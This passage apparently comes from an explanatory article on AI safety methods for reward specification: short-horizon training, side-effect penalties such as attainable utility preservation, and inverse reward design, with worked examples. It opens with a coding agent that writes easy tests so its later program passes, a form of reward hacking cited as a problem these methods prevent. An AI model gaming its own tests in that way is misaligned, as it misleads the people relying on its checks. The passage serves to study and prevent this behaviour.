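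The same report is more positive about short-horizon training, which credits each action only with the rewards that soon follow it. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. If training credits the test-writing step with the program's later success, the agent has a reason to write easy tests. Short-horizon training removes this credit, and a supervisor's approval of each step can supply the missing guidance. According to the report, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this approach can prevent multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including in a task like this one.

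### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list every side effect can penalize change in general. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives the usual form of such a reward as

r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β is a weight. The choice of baseline affects what the agent learns. If the baseline is the state at the start, a cleaning robot also loses reward when the residents move a chair, so it has a reason to move the chair back. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, it doesn't.

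Attainable utility preservation measures change by what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could earn under that reward after taking action a in state s. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares this with the return after doing nothing, written ∅:

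penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty/scale

The scale can be the sum of the returns after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

In an invented example, a robot can deliver a parcel by walking either round a flower bed or across it. The auxiliary rewards are for reaching the garden gate and for picking a flower, and each route counts as a single action.

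| | Do nothing | Walk round | Walk across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the delivery | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Attainable return: gate | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Attainable return: flower | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty/scale | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Reward with λ = 10 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The robot walks round the flower bed, although its task reward doesn't include flowers. Walking across it would also make the gate easier to reach, and the penalty counts this gain as well as the loss of the flowers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalizing change in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

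The weight λ still needs tuning. Below 6 the robot tramples the flowers, and above 40 it leaves the parcel where it is. This reflects the main objection to side-effect penalties, that they can't distinguish damage from the change the designer wants. A large λ is especially unsuitable for an agent meant to make big changes, such as one that rebuilds a company's software. The method can also miss harm that leaves the agent's own options intact. For example, the robot may not be penalized for frightening a child on its way, because it can still reach the gate and pick a flower.

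*Conservative Agency* reports that the method tends to preserve an agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even if that reward is not in the auxiliary set. This matters because a designer who could list the correct reward wouldn't need the penalty. According to *Be Considerate*, early tests covered simple problems, and later work succeeded with only one auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that in practice the agent uses learned estimates instead of the true attainable returns. If an estimate is wrong for an unfamiliar action, the penalty will be wrong too.

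In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism* used the method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Doing nothing is much harder to define as a baseline for an assistant that manages someone's correspondence than for a robot in a garden, because leaving a message unanswered can do as much damage as sending a bad reply.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

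*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) changes how the agent interprets its reward. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the written numbers carry little information about anything else. The agent therefore treats them as evidence about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption: a designer is likely to choose a written reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. In symbols,

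P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J)

where J is the true return, in the training environment, of a policy that follows the written reward, and β sets how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a delivery robot is trained in a garden that has paths and grass but no water. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each path tile and −3 for each grass tile, and never thinks about water, so its weight is 0. A true water weight of −10, 0 or 10 would lead to the same behaviour in this garden. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about which of the three is right, and if they were equally likely beforehand, they still are.

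The robot then moves to a garden with a pond. The direct route crosses two path tiles and one water tile, and the way round crosses six path tiles:

| Route | Written reward | Possible true rewards | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the pond | −2 | −12, −2 or 8 | −2 | −12 |
| Round the pond | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that follows the written reward goes through the pond, and so does one that considers all three possibilities but maximises the average reward across them. The robot avoids the pond only if it is also risk-averse, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to make a robot risk-averse, such as taking the worst case for each state or each whole route, or comparing rewards with those of a familiar reference point.

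This kind of caution applies to anything new, whether or not it is dangerous. The robot would avoid a new footbridge for the same reason it avoids the pond, and if every route contained something new, it might not deliver the parcel. The method also assumes that the written reward works in training. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, more than half the people submitted a reward that failed to express the task in one of the possible layouts. An agent that took such a reward as good evidence would draw the wrong conclusions even about situations the designer had considered.

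*Inverse Reward Design* reports that the approach reduces both side effects and reward hacking, and describes a system that detects unfamiliar situations from high-dimensional features. The 2023 follow-up still calculates rewards from weights on the features of each state. This method suits a map with a few kinds of terrain better than a conversation, where a designer would have to find features for honesty or tact. Even on a map, the features have to distinguish new terrain from familiar terrain. If the robot's camera system labels still water as grey paving, the robot calculates a reward with no uncertainty and walks into the water.
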